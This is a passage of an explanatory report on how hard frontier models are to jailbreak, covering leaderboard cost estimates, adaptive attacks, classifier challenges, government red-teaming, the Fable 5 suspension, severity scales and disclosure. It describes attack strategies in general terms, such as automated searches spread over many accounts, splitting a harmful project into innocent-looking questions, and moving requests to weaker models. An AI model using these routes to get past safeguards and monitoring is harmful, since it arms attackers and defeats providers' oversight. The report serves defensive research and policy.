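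The missed successes probably make the counts for Grok and Gemini too low, because a jailbreak must score 75% to count as universal. At these average error rates, a jailbreak that actually works on 90% of requests would score about 69%. It would have to work on about 98% to score 75%.

The problem is worst in biology, where the grader missed a third of the true successes. At that rate, even a jailbreak that always worked would score about 67%. This may partly explain why random search found no universal biology jailbreak for Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the team found ten for Grok 4.3. The providers' filters probably matter more. They blocked over 80% of the plain biology requests to Grok 4.5, and nearly all of those to Gemini, before the model began to answer.

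The validation is least informative about the two models that resisted the jailbreaks, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The 600 answers included 100 from each, but none of these was a true jailbreak, so the team couldn't measure how often the grader misses jailbreaks in answers from Claude or GPT models.

### What the prices mean

The $58 and $278 are averages that the team calculated by dividing its spending on random search against each model by the number of universal jailbreaks found. This implies total spending of about $3,700 for Grok 4.5 and $5,000 for Gemini. An attacker needs only one jailbreak, but finding it may cost more than the average. If the successful jailbreaks are all versions of a single idea, they are harder to find than the same number of unrelated ones.

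Timm and colleagues therefore also modelled an attacker who tries combinations in random order and stops at the first success. The attacker tests each combination on eight requests, then tests the promising ones on up to 103 to confirm that they are reliable. The estimated cost is the price of a prompt multiplied by the average number of prompts per combination and the number of combinations the attacker goes through before one works. The team raises this estimate if the successful combinations share many building blocks.

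On this measure, a universal jailbreak costs $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the domain and excluding biology. Skipping the eight-request screen raises the cost to between $719 and $954 for Grok and between $1,900 and $6,200 for Gemini. FAR.AI's announcement gives an average cost of $24 for breaking Grok in the cyber domain, much less than the $206 the modelled attacker would spend there.

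When a search finds nothing, the formula gives an infinite cost. The team instead assumed the highest success rate reasonably compatible with finding nothing. A search that should produce three successes on average will produce none about 5% of the time, so they calculated the cost as if the pool had held three. This gave a lower bound of about $14,200. The bound is the same for Fable 5, for GPT-5.6 Sol, and for Grok and Gemini in biology, so it reflects the size of the search more than the strength of any one model.

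FAR.AI describes the spread between models as more than a hundredfold, comparing the $58 average with the $14,200 bound. When both figures use the modelled attacker's costs, the gap is at least 70 to 140 times for Grok, depending on the domain, and at least 24 to 46 times for Gemini. The ranking of the models is more reliable than the size of the gap, because it stayed the same when the team varied its cost model's assumptions. All the prices assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software.

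### What does a result of zero mean?

Finding no universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random tries limits how common they are likely to be. If a fraction q of all combinations worked, the chance that all 1,000 tries fail would be (1 − q)¹⁰⁰⁰. That chance is 5% when q is about 0.3%, so a larger fraction is unlikely. FAR.AI uses the slightly more cautious Wilson interval, which has an upper limit of about 0.4%.

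In a space of 100 million combinations, 0.3% to 0.4% would be 300,000 to 400,000 working jailbreaks, so the result is compatible with anywhere from none to several hundred thousand. If 0.3% of combinations worked, an attacker drawing at random would need about 330 tries on average to find one.

Even this limit holds only if the sample represents all 100 million combinations. The team sampled about 43 combinations from each of the 23 core strategies, although some strategies may account for far more of the 100 million than others. The evidence for any single strategy is also weak, because even if all 43 of its sampled combinations fail, up to about 7% of its combinations could still work.

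The red-teamer's 500 failures don't give a limit of this kind, because the red-teamer didn't choose the combinations at random. They are still better evidence in practice, because the chosen combinations were 12 times as likely as random ones to work on Grok and about 26 times as likely on Gemini, yet none worked on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone with similar skill and the same building blocks would probably need well over 500 attempts, or a different approach, to succeed.

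An attacker may do better with methods that FAR.AI's leaderboard doesn't test. The leaderboard uses only attacks written in advance, and its scripted follow-up messages stay the same whatever the model replies. FAR.AI left out methods that search for a weakness by repeatedly adjusting to the model's responses, because running them on so many combinations would have cost too much. It found no universal cyber jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the UK AI Security Institute's testers found some for GPT-5.6. OpenAI may have fixed these before FAR.AI ran its test.

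### Fixed and adaptive attacks

A fixed list of attacks tends to overstate robustness because developers can train a model to refuse every prompt on it, and providers routinely patch attacks that have circulated widely. A good score may then show only that the developer had already dealt with those particular prompts. For this reason, Timm and colleagues rewrote public jailbreaks before using them. A real attacker can go further and tailor an attack to the specific defence, which is called an adaptive attack.

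Nasr and colleagues, whose team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. The designers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks got past most of them more than 90% of the time. One defence let through 2% of a fixed set of attacks and 96% of the adaptive ones.

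Only two of the 12 defences mainly target jailbreaks; most of the others target prompt injection. Those two did no better than the rest. Adaptive attacks succeeded 98% of the time against a protective instruction added to the prompt, and 100% against Circuit Breakers, a method that trains the model on examples of attacks. Image recognition researchers had already learned that training against a fixed set of attacks gives little protection against new ones.

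These results don't predict how well a novice would do against a commercial model. Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all, so they assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power. In some tests the attacker could also see a detector's confidence score, which an ordinary user of a served model would not. Success against one defence rose from 76% to 95% once the attacker knew how it worked. The study is strong evidence against relying on a near-zero score from a fixed list, but it gives little idea of how hard it would be to break a well-defended service.

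Automated attacks can miss weaknesses that people find. Nasr and colleagues ran an online competition with more than 500 participants and compared the results with their own search software on some of the tests. The software succeeded in 69% of cases, while the participants collectively succeeded in all of them. The participants' result combines the efforts of hundreds of people, so it doesn't show what a typical attacker could do. But a provider has to worry about every attacker, because any one of them could publish a working jailbreak.

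Nasr and colleagues recommend that developers use human attackers and tell them how the defences work. Bug bounties and government red-teaming come closer to this than leaderboards do, but their results are hard to compare because each team uses its own methods. They are also slow, and Knight and colleagues note that a single weakness can take hours to find. Fixed tests remain useful for comparing models because every model can face the same attacks. FAR.AI could run the same 1,500 on each model within two weeks of testing.

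## How well have the strongest served defences held?

Anthropic ran its public challenge from 3 to 10 February 2025 on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by its Constitutional Classifiers. Participants tried to get the model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Sharma and colleagues counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chat interactions and about 3,700 hours of work. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had used a universal jailbreak. Another used a jailbreak that was close to universal, but had to feed the model parts of the last answer and rework the technique for some of the other questions.

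The challenge opened without prizes. Two days later, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to answer all eight questions and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. It eventually paid the four winners a total of $55,000. HackerOne, which helped run the challenge, gives the same dates, participant count and total payout in *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. The participant count, 339, is also the number of people who passed the first question, so it probably leaves out those who failed it.

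The 3,700 hours are the combined effort of all participants, about 11 hours each, so they don't measure how long one attacker would need. In some ways the challenge was easier than a real attack. An automated grader told participants immediately whether an answer was good enough, whereas someone making a weapon would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged throughout and did not act against participants who repeatedly triggered them. On the other hand, the challenge lasted only a week, and an attacker who hoped to use or sell a jailbreak had a reason not to take part.

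Anthropic had already run a closed programme that offered 183 people up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all ten of its forbidden questions. They spent more than 3,000 hours over two months, and none succeeded. But they were attacking the prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so their failure is weak evidence that a system a company could sell would resist jailbreaks as well.

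Sharma and colleagues also tested the usable version of the classifiers on 10,000 automatically generated jailbreak prompts. These succeeded 86% of the time against Claude alone and 4.4% of the time (about 440 prompts) with the classifiers.

Cunningham and colleagues report the same kind of test on the January 2026 version of the classifiers. In more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, no attack got answers to all eight target questions as detailed as an undefended model's. If attackers found universal jailbreaks at a steady rate of one per 3,700 hours, as in the public challenge, they would find none in 1,700 hours about 63% of the time, and none in 3,000 hours, the length of the closed programme, about 44% of the time. Neither result would therefore be surprising even if the defence were no stronger than the one that was broken in February 2025.

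### What hundreds of thousands of queries give away

The red team of the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has also tested these defences. In February 2026, an automated attack described in AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* produced universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's classifiers for about $330 and against OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5 for about $210. But the attack needed about 660,000 queries in the first case and 800,000 in the second, on accounts exempt from bans.

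The prices don't include labour. AISI spent months on the research, and a researcher at a leading AI company needed several weeks to reproduce it with AISI's help. This work is far beyond the novices whom Anthropic's classifiers are mainly meant to stop, but a novice could still use a jailbreak that someone else found.

For a defender, the number of queries matters more than the price. A classifier that screens one query at a time blocks each query that sets off an alarm, but doesn't connect it to earlier alarms. If only 1% of the 660,000 queries set off an alarm, there would be 6,600 alarms. At the 0.05% refusal rate that Anthropic measured on ordinary traffic, harmless users would have to send about 13 million requests to set off as many. Thousands of alarms from one source are therefore very hard to explain as harmless use.

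AISI therefore recommends "batch-level monitoring", which looks for suspicious patterns across many interactions. It thinks better classifiers alone may be a poor answer to such attacks. On a standard account, repeated alarms would probably have led to a ban long before the attack finished. Both companies have since added measures against this attack.

An attacker can respond by spreading the queries over many accounts. If a provider bans an account after ten alarms, 6,600 alarms would use up 660 accounts, which is expensive and inconvenient but possible. The provider then has to recognise that the accounts belong to the same attacker, for example because their prompts are nearly identical.

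Monitoring across queries is also much better at catching the search for a jailbreak than its later use. A finished universal jailbreak sets off few alarms because it is designed to get past the classifier, and someone who buys one starts with no history of failed attempts. The provider's best chance is to detect the search and fix the weakness before the attacker has a working jailbreak to sell.

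### AISI's tests of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6

OpenAI's cybersecurity safeguards took less time to break. AISI needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 when it tested the model in spring 2026, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had flagged, including tasks that the model carries out as an agent over many steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI couldn't check how well the final safeguards held because the deployed version had a configuration problem.

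Before it released GPT-5.6 in July 2026, OpenAI tested the safeguards more intensively than for any earlier model. Its automated search for universal jailbreaks used more than 700,000 hours of computing on A100 chips or their equivalent. OpenAI tried the best jailbreak from this search on CyberGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks. With the safeguards on, an attacker using the jailbreak could solve 10% of the tasks. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, the same attack solved none.

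The retest confirms that the repair worked against that attack. It is much weaker evidence about new attacks, because OpenAI had used the first result to decide what to strengthen. OpenAI expects that some universal jailbreaks exist for any model, and says it aims to make finding them take considerable time and effort.

Four private red-teaming organisations had access to GPT-5.6 from 3 June and tested it for more than a month. OpenAI says it mitigated everything they found before launch. AISI also tested the model in several rounds, and OpenAI improved the system between rounds using the jailbreaks AISI reported. AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. Some of them let the model carry out long tasks such as discovering vulnerabilities and developing exploits.

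By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks that AISI reported, but AISI expects more testing to turn up similar ones. OpenAI published these findings on 9 July. The card's August update has the same passage and includes no further round of testing by AISI.

The private testers and AISI had help that an ordinary attacker wouldn't have. They could read the reasoning of the safety reasoner, the model that decides whether to block an answer, and they saw at once how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. AISI also had the exact wording of the policy. An ordinary attacker whose prompt fails mostly learns only that it failed. "Within hours" is therefore a lower estimate of how long an ordinary attacker would need, and OpenAI's card gives no basis for saying how much longer it would take.

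The gap between these hours and the 3,700 in Anthropic's challenge doesn't mean that one company's defences are hundreds of times stronger. The attackers in Anthropic's challenge were mostly volunteers who couldn't see inside the system, while AISI's are specialists who could. The tests also covered different subjects. Harmful requests are harder to tell from legitimate ones in cybersecurity than in chemical weapons, because defenders look for the same software flaws as criminals.

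### One model, two results

GPT-5.6 Sol also did very well in testing for FAR.AI's leaderboard, published the same month. The testers found no universal jailbreak for it in any domain, including cybersecurity.

| | FAR.AI | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Version tested | The deployed model, July 2026 | Successive versions before launch |
| Attacks | 1,500 combinations, written in advance | Attacks developed for this system |
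| What the testers could see | The model's replies | Replies, policy wording, classifier labels and the safety reasoner's reasoning |
| Universal cyber jailbreaks | None | Found in every round |

*How the two tests of GPT-5.6 differed.*

OpenAI's repairs before FAR.AI's test probably explain some of the difference. They are unlikely to explain all of it, because AISI kept finding new jailbreaks after each set of repairs and expected to find more after launch.

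The attackers' skill and freedom to adapt probably matter more. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes the attacker behind its main figures as "low-effort" and says that an expert who learns from each result could probably find many more jailbreaks.

The two results are compatible if recombining public techniques rarely exposes GPT-5.6 Sol's remaining weaknesses, but specialists who know how the defence works can find them. Having AISI's team attack the released model from an ordinary account would help separate the effect of their skill from that of their inside knowledge.

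An attacker who can hire such a specialist for a few hours may pay far less than the $14,000 or more that FAR.AI estimated for a search with its toolkit.

Accounts of how hard models are to jailbreak often disagree. Davies, who works on AISI's red team, points out that models look very easy to break on social media and hard to break in some company papers. Much of the difference comes from what people count as a jailbreak, since someone posting online may be satisfied with a single harmful answer.

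### How much ability does a jailbroken model lose?

Even when a jailbreak gets past every safeguard, it can make the model less capable. Disguising a question in a complicated prompt, for example, gives the model extra work and may make its answer worse. Researchers call this loss the jailbreak tax. If it were large and reliable, a developer could count it as an extra layer of protection.

In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much capability five Claude models lost when jailbroken. They asked the models multiple-choice questions from five biology benchmarks, which were harmless stand-ins for dangerous questions, with and without each of 28 jailbreaks. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced red-teamers. For each jailbreak and benchmark, the team tried ten ways of drawing out a good answer and kept the best result, as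 a determined attacker would.

When jailbroken, Claude Haiku 4.5, the least capable model tested, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy. Claude Opus 4.6, allowed to reason for as long as it could before answering, lost 7.7%. These are falls of 20.4 and 7.1 percentage points, which implies that Haiku's accuracy fell from roughly 62% to 41% and Opus's from roughly 92% to 85%. The jailbroken Opus 4.6 still did better on every benchmark than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak.

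Part of the reason is that stronger models could decipher disguised questions that weaker models often couldn't. The loss therefore shrinks as models become more capable of helping with something dangerous, which makes it a less reliable safeguard.

The average of 7.7% probably also overstates how much performance an attacker would lose. It covers all 28 jailbreaks, most of which don't get past Anthropic's current classifiers, and an attacker will use one that does. The jailbreak that evaded the classifiers most reliably reduced Opus 4.6's performance by only about 2%.

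Jailbreaks reduced performance more on tasks that need more reasoning. Across all the models, the average loss was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, the benchmark that depended most on reasoning, and 12.0% on the one that depended most on recalling facts. In a preliminary experiment with a version of Opus 4.6 trained without refusals, some of the jailbreaks reduced performance on an agentic biology task by 40%. This suggests the loss might still be substantial for an attacker who wants a model to run a long project rather than answer questions.

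By contrast, OpenAI found that jailbreaking GPT-5.6 Sol caused little loss of ability. With blocking switched off to isolate the jailbreak's effect, the model solved 83.0% of the CyberGym tasks with OpenAI's best automated jailbreak and 83.6% without it. These tasks can require using software tools hundreds of times, so jailbreaks don't always cause a large loss of ability on long tasks. AISI's jailbreaks also appeared to leave the model's abilities intact on public hacking benchmarks.

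Zhu and colleagues conclude that a safety case (a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptably low) shouldn't assume any loss unless the developer has tested the particular model, jailbreak and task. That seems right, but they studied only one company's models, and multiple-choice questions are an imperfect substitute for the open-ended advice an attacker needs. Adapting the jailbreaks to each model, which they didn't do, would probably have reduced the loss further.

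### Requests that look harmless one at a time

All of these attacks are attempts to get a forbidden request past a safeguard, but an attacker may not need to make such a request. Many harmful projects consist largely of ordinary steps, and someone could ask about each step separately, in words a student or an engineer might use.

Better refusals can't fully solve this, because a safeguard that sees only the question has to treat an attacker and a student the same way if they send exactly the same question. Even a perfect classifier of individual requests would let the attacker get help with every step that has an innocent use, unless the provider refused that help to everyone.

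OpenAI's plans for biology and chemistry centre on a similar problem. In its card, the company says it expects the main route to severe harm to be "persistent probing for dual-use biological and chemical content", meaning repeated requests for information that has both legitimate and harmful uses.

A provider can respond by refusing more of the ordinary steps, as OpenAI does with troubleshooting respiratory virus experiments. This leaves attackers with fewer useful pieces to collect, but it also leaves researchers with less help, and a provider can't extend such refusals very far without refusing to teach biology.

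The other response is to assess an account's questions together. Suppose that a project can be split into 20 ordinary questions, and that a harmless user has an independent 1% chance of asking each one in a given month. Fewer than two such users in a million would ask five or more by coincidence, so five of these questions from the same account are quite strong evidence, even though each is worthless as evidence alone. The chances aren't independent for virologists, so they would still need vetted access.

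There is little public evidence on how well providers' reviews across conversations work. OpenAI publishes the share of high-risk examples that its real-time monitors catch, but gives no comparable figure when it describes its enforcement against accounts. Publishing one would be difficult, because a fair test needs realistic examples of projects split over weeks, and details of what the system misses would help attackers.

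An attacker can also divide the work among several models. They might send a well-defended model only the questions that look harmless and give the rest to a less guarded one. They then don't need to jailbreak the well-defended model, and its provider sees only part of the project, which may look innocent.

An attacker may end up using a weakly defended model without planning to. FAR.AI argues in its announcement that someone whose request is refused by one model will probably try others until they give up, attract attention or find one weak enough. Of the four models on its leaderboard, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro would have been weak enough.

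Providers could detect more of this by comparing what they see, but each would have to share information about its users' conversations with competitors. They would still miss any part of the work done on an open-weight model that the attacker runs privately.

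## How serious is a given jailbreak?

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 because of a reported jailbreak. The order applied both inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's own non-citizen staff, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. The department lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day, after 19 days offline. Mythos 5 came back only for a select group of US organisations, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*.

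Researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt Fable 5 so that it identified a number of software vulnerabilities, flaws an attacker might use to break in. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic mentions only Amazon in its account. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from a Washington think tank, says researchers at several other companies had jailbroken the model too. It adds that the department acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access to the model. No government had used export controls to restrict an AI model before.

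### What remains in dispute

Anthropic complied with the order but disagreed with it, and called the finding a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*. CNAS reports that Anthropic also said it had received only "verbal evidence". The administration said the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner".

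Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government. In its tests, less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, down to Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration exploit. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had only worked on requests within its safety margin, which are probably harmless.

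If that is right, the jailbreak gave an attacker nothing they couldn't have got from a weaker model. But the tests come from Anthropic, whose model the government had restricted, and its post doesn't describe how it prompted the other models. The prompts matter because a model can find a flaw much more easily if it is told which part of the code to look at. The comparison also covers only what the researchers got out of Fable 5, and someone else might have taken the same technique further.

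Before the model returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocks more harmless requests than before during routine coding and debugging. By Anthropic's own account, the fix therefore withholds help that other models already give. The company says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong". That judgement is about the safeguards in general and doesn't establish how serious Amazon's finding was.

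Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to its most capable new models and their safeguards, and to tell it quickly about significant jailbreaks. The next dispute should therefore be better informed, but the promises don't include a way to settle it.

### Anthropic's severity scale

Some jailbreaks will always exist, so developers and governments need to know which ones to worry about. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, cites a June 2026 proof by Apostol Vassilev of the US standards agency NIST that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. The proof doesn't establish how hard the remaining jailbreaks are to find or how much harm they allow.

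Anthropic has proposed a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, which Mitchell (2026) reported on 3 July in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If each level were five times as serious as the last, for instance, a CJS-4 jailbreak would be 125 times as serious as a CJS-1.

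Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Weaker models or ordinary tools can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many distinct offensive tasks it works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and types of attack |
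| Ease of weaponisation | How much work separates the technique from a working attack | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

*The four axes of Anthropic's draft scale.*

Capability gain depends on the quality of the answers. Suppose a jailbroken model reports 100 vulnerabilities and only five are real. An expert could pick out the five, but a novice couldn't, so the attacker still needs much of the expertise the model was supposed to replace. Anthropic lowers the score in such cases.

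Assessors add up the four scores to get a provisional level, which they can raise but not lower. They can raise it because a sum gives too little weight to a single extreme feature, such as one output that reveals an unknown critical flaw in widely used software. They can also raise it when a developer has no quick fix, or when the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with another open one.

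Making the computed level a floor also prevents a developer from calculating an inconvenient rating and then arguing for a lower one, but the developer can still score the axes too low in the first place.

If a jailbreak's capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. The other three axes describe how widely and quickly an attacker's new abilities could spread, so they don't matter if there are no new abilities. Without this rule, a famous one-line trick that gets a model to explain textbook attacks could get a high rating just because it is broad, easy and public.

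Under this rule, a jailbreak with even a slight gain keeps all its points from the other axes, while one with no gain loses them all, so a small difference in gain can change the rating a lot. Anthropic's tests of the Amazon finding, if accepted, imply a gain of zero or close to it. The finding might therefore rate as only informational, even though it took a model offline for 19 days, and someone who doubted the tests could rate it noticeably higher.

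### Log4Shell, then and now

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in very widely used logging software. The flaw became public in December 2021 and let attackers run their own code on other people's servers.

If an attacker had used a jailbreak to get a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021, and no other tool or model could have, they would have had a way into a huge number of systems whose owners didn't know they were exposed. Anthropic treats this hypothetical case as a severe jailbreak.

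If someone jailbreaks a present-day model and it finds the same flaw, the capability gain is zero, since the flaw is now public and every scanner detects it. The level drops to CJS-0 because the available tools have changed, even though the model did the same thing in both cases.

A severity rating should therefore include a date and the model it applies to. As other tools improve, a developer can reasonably downgrade an old jailbreak and work on something else. The same prompt might also unlock much more in next year's model than in this year's.

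### The disputed baseline

People can disagree about which tools count as already available. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) called the choice of baseline "an open question" a year before the Fable 5 suspension. Anthropic's draft counts other, weaker AI models as existing tools, so one company's poor safeguards can lower the severity of another company's jailbreaks. If Grok will write an exploit for anyone who asks, a jailbreak that gets Claude to write the same exploit provides no gain.

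Scoring a jailbreak against the best tool already available seems right for deciding what to fix first, since a sensible attacker would just use Grok. It works less well for measuring how risk builds up across the industry. Suppose five models come out in succession, and each jailbroken model cuts the time needed for an attack by 20% compared with the best tool available before it. Each jailbreak looks like a modest gain, but together they cut the time to 0.8⁵, or about a third, of what it was. A developer could show this cumulative effect by publishing a second score against the tools available on some fixed date.

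Disputes about facts, such as whether GPT-5.5 can find a given flaw, are easier to settle because someone can run the test. CNAS proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) reproduce newly reported jailbreaks, try variants, and test them on models from across the industry before the government decides how to respond. If this process had existed in June, the government could have checked Anthropic's comparison itself, perhaps before it issued the order.

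### The Frontier Model Forum's version

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of a common framework for rating cyber jailbreaks. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) compares it to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates ordinary software flaws from 0 to 10. The Forum's framework closely follows Anthropic's draft. According to Kumari, the Forum's four factors are capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery.

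The factors differ somewhat in what they cover. Anthropic's breadth axis counts the distinct tasks on which a technique works, while the Forum's scope also includes how powerful the unlocked capability is. A narrow jailbreak that unlocks one very powerful ability might therefore score lower on Anthropic's axis than on the Forum's. Anthropic considers how hard a technique is to reproduce when scoring ease of weaponisation, while the Forum does so when scoring ease of discovery.

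CNAS had suggested a different set of axes in June, before Anthropic published its own.

| Question | Anthropic's draft | Frontier Model Forum 1.0 | CNAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the attacker gain? | Capability gain | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How widely does it work? | Breadth | Capability scope | Universality |
| How hard is it to use? | Ease of weaponisation | Ease of deployment | No separate axis |
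| How easily can others get it? | Discoverability | Ease of discovery | Diffusion |
| Does it survive long tasks? | No separate axis | No separate axis | Depth |

*Approximate correspondence between the three proposals.*

Depth is a useful addition, because a jailbreak that works for one answer may fail when the model works as an agent for hours. CNAS reports that the UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours, but needed days to extend it to agentic work. Anthropic's draft could reflect this distinction only in its scores for breadth or ease of weaponisation.

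The larger change is that the Frontier Model Forum now maintains the framework. The Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* lists six member firms: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. If all six used the same scale, they could at least mean the same thing by "high severity". SpaceXAI is not on that list, though its Grok 4.5 had the most universal jailbreaks of the four models on FAR.AI's leaderboard. The Forum describes version 1.0 as an initial release that it will test on different jailbreaks, and is taking public comments until 21 December 2026.

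### Developers grading themselves

Even with a shared scale, each developer rates its own failures. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, argue that developers have a reason to underrate them, because companies like to advertise how well their models withstand testing. They also say that developers often use unpublished criteria, so a finding that one company treats as top severity may barely interest another. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers, and he says those developers also contest the severity of its findings.

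The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the safety frameworks of leading developers sometimes lack "genuinely independent audits". A Resilient Cyber article compares a scale run by AI developers to software vendors maintaining their own vulnerability scores, and would prefer that an independent standards group run it, such as OWASP, a software security organisation. The article's author has an interest in this too, because he is a founding member of OWASP's scoring project for AI.

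In the developers' defence, they know their systems best and can start work on a fix immediately. Publishing the scale also makes their ratings easier to challenge. For example, an outside expert can check a claim that the capability gain is zero by giving the same task to other models, but has little way to check "we consider this minor". Barton-Cooper and Gleave support Anthropic's scale for similar reasons, and want developers to extend the work to other catastrophic risks. They also propose allowing appeals to an independent expert. A company's leadership would have to approve any decision to overrule the expert, and the company would publish how often this happened.

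That seems better than having a government do all the rating. The Fable 5 episode gives little reason to think that officials working from a disputed report will rate a jailbreak more accurately than the model's developer, though officials have less reason to play down its severity.

Even a score assigned honestly can mislead people who rely on it too much. According to Resilient Cyber, one study found that choosing which software flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone worked no better than choosing at random. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since stopped using CVSS scores to set federal repair deadlines. CVSS doesn't show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether attackers can reach the affected system. A jailbreak score similarly doesn't show where the model is used, and a jailbroken customer service chatbot is much less dangerous than a jailbroken agent that controls a company's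 servers.

This objection is strongest when an attacker hijacks a model that someone else has deployed. An attacker who jailbreaks a model through their own account controls the deployment and can connect the model to any tools they like, so a general rating is more informative. Organisations that run agents would still have to add their own context to the score, and Resilient Cyber expects that most won't, just as most didn't with CVSS.

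### Reporting a jailbreak

Developers can only rate the jailbreaks they hear about, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that researchers often have no safe way to report one. Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they have for reporting security flaws. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Testing a model for harmful answers also breaks developers' usage policies, so a researcher who reports a jailbreak may be taking a legal risk.

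Google argues that jailbreaks don't suit reporting programmes because they take long-term work across several disciplines to fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. There is some evidence for both views. Anthropic blocked the technique in Amazon's report within three weeks, but the UK AI Security Institute kept finding new jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 after each round of repairs. Even if the underlying weakness takes years to fix, a developer can still use a report to block one technique, as long as someone reads the report.

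OpenAI and Anthropic pay for reports of jailbreaks that help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. To take part, researchers must be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's terms forbid participants to disclose a jailbreak without its consent, even after it has fixed the problem. Barton-Cooper and Gleave find it unclear whether participants may warn another company whose model has the same weakness.

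Some secrecy is justified, since publishing a working jailbreak before the developer has fixed it would make it available to every attacker. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this but want it to be narrower. They would keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential, and let researchers describe their findings in general terms after a fix or a set period. They would also let researchers tell governments and other affected developers.

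Anthropic already runs a similar programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing an agreement. They can also tell other affected companies, and can publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. The programme pays nothing, so submitting to it is less attractive than claiming a bounty or selling to a criminal. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic opened it because of the pressure it faced after the suspension, and they would like to see the same kind of programme for weapons jailbreaks.

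Secrecy also affects the severity rating. Under Anthropic's draft, a jailbreak that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores zero for discoverability. That score makes sense if nobody else is likely to find the jailbreak, but an attacker could still find it independently. If the reporter found it in an afternoon using public methods, others probably will too, and zero would be much too low.

For the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would collect reports, rate them on one scale, notify every affected developer at once, and publish how long each company takes to fix the reported problems. The CERT Coordination Center has done similar work for software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into CERT's process.

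Such a clearinghouse would hold a collection of working jailbreaks that criminals and spies would want to steal. Deciding when publication is safe would also be harder than it is for software flaws, because a patch can often remove a flaw completely, while a retrained classifier may block the reported prompt but miss a close variant. The clearinghouse would therefore need to test each fix against new variants before allowing publication.

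## What happens to refusals when users can fine-tune a model?

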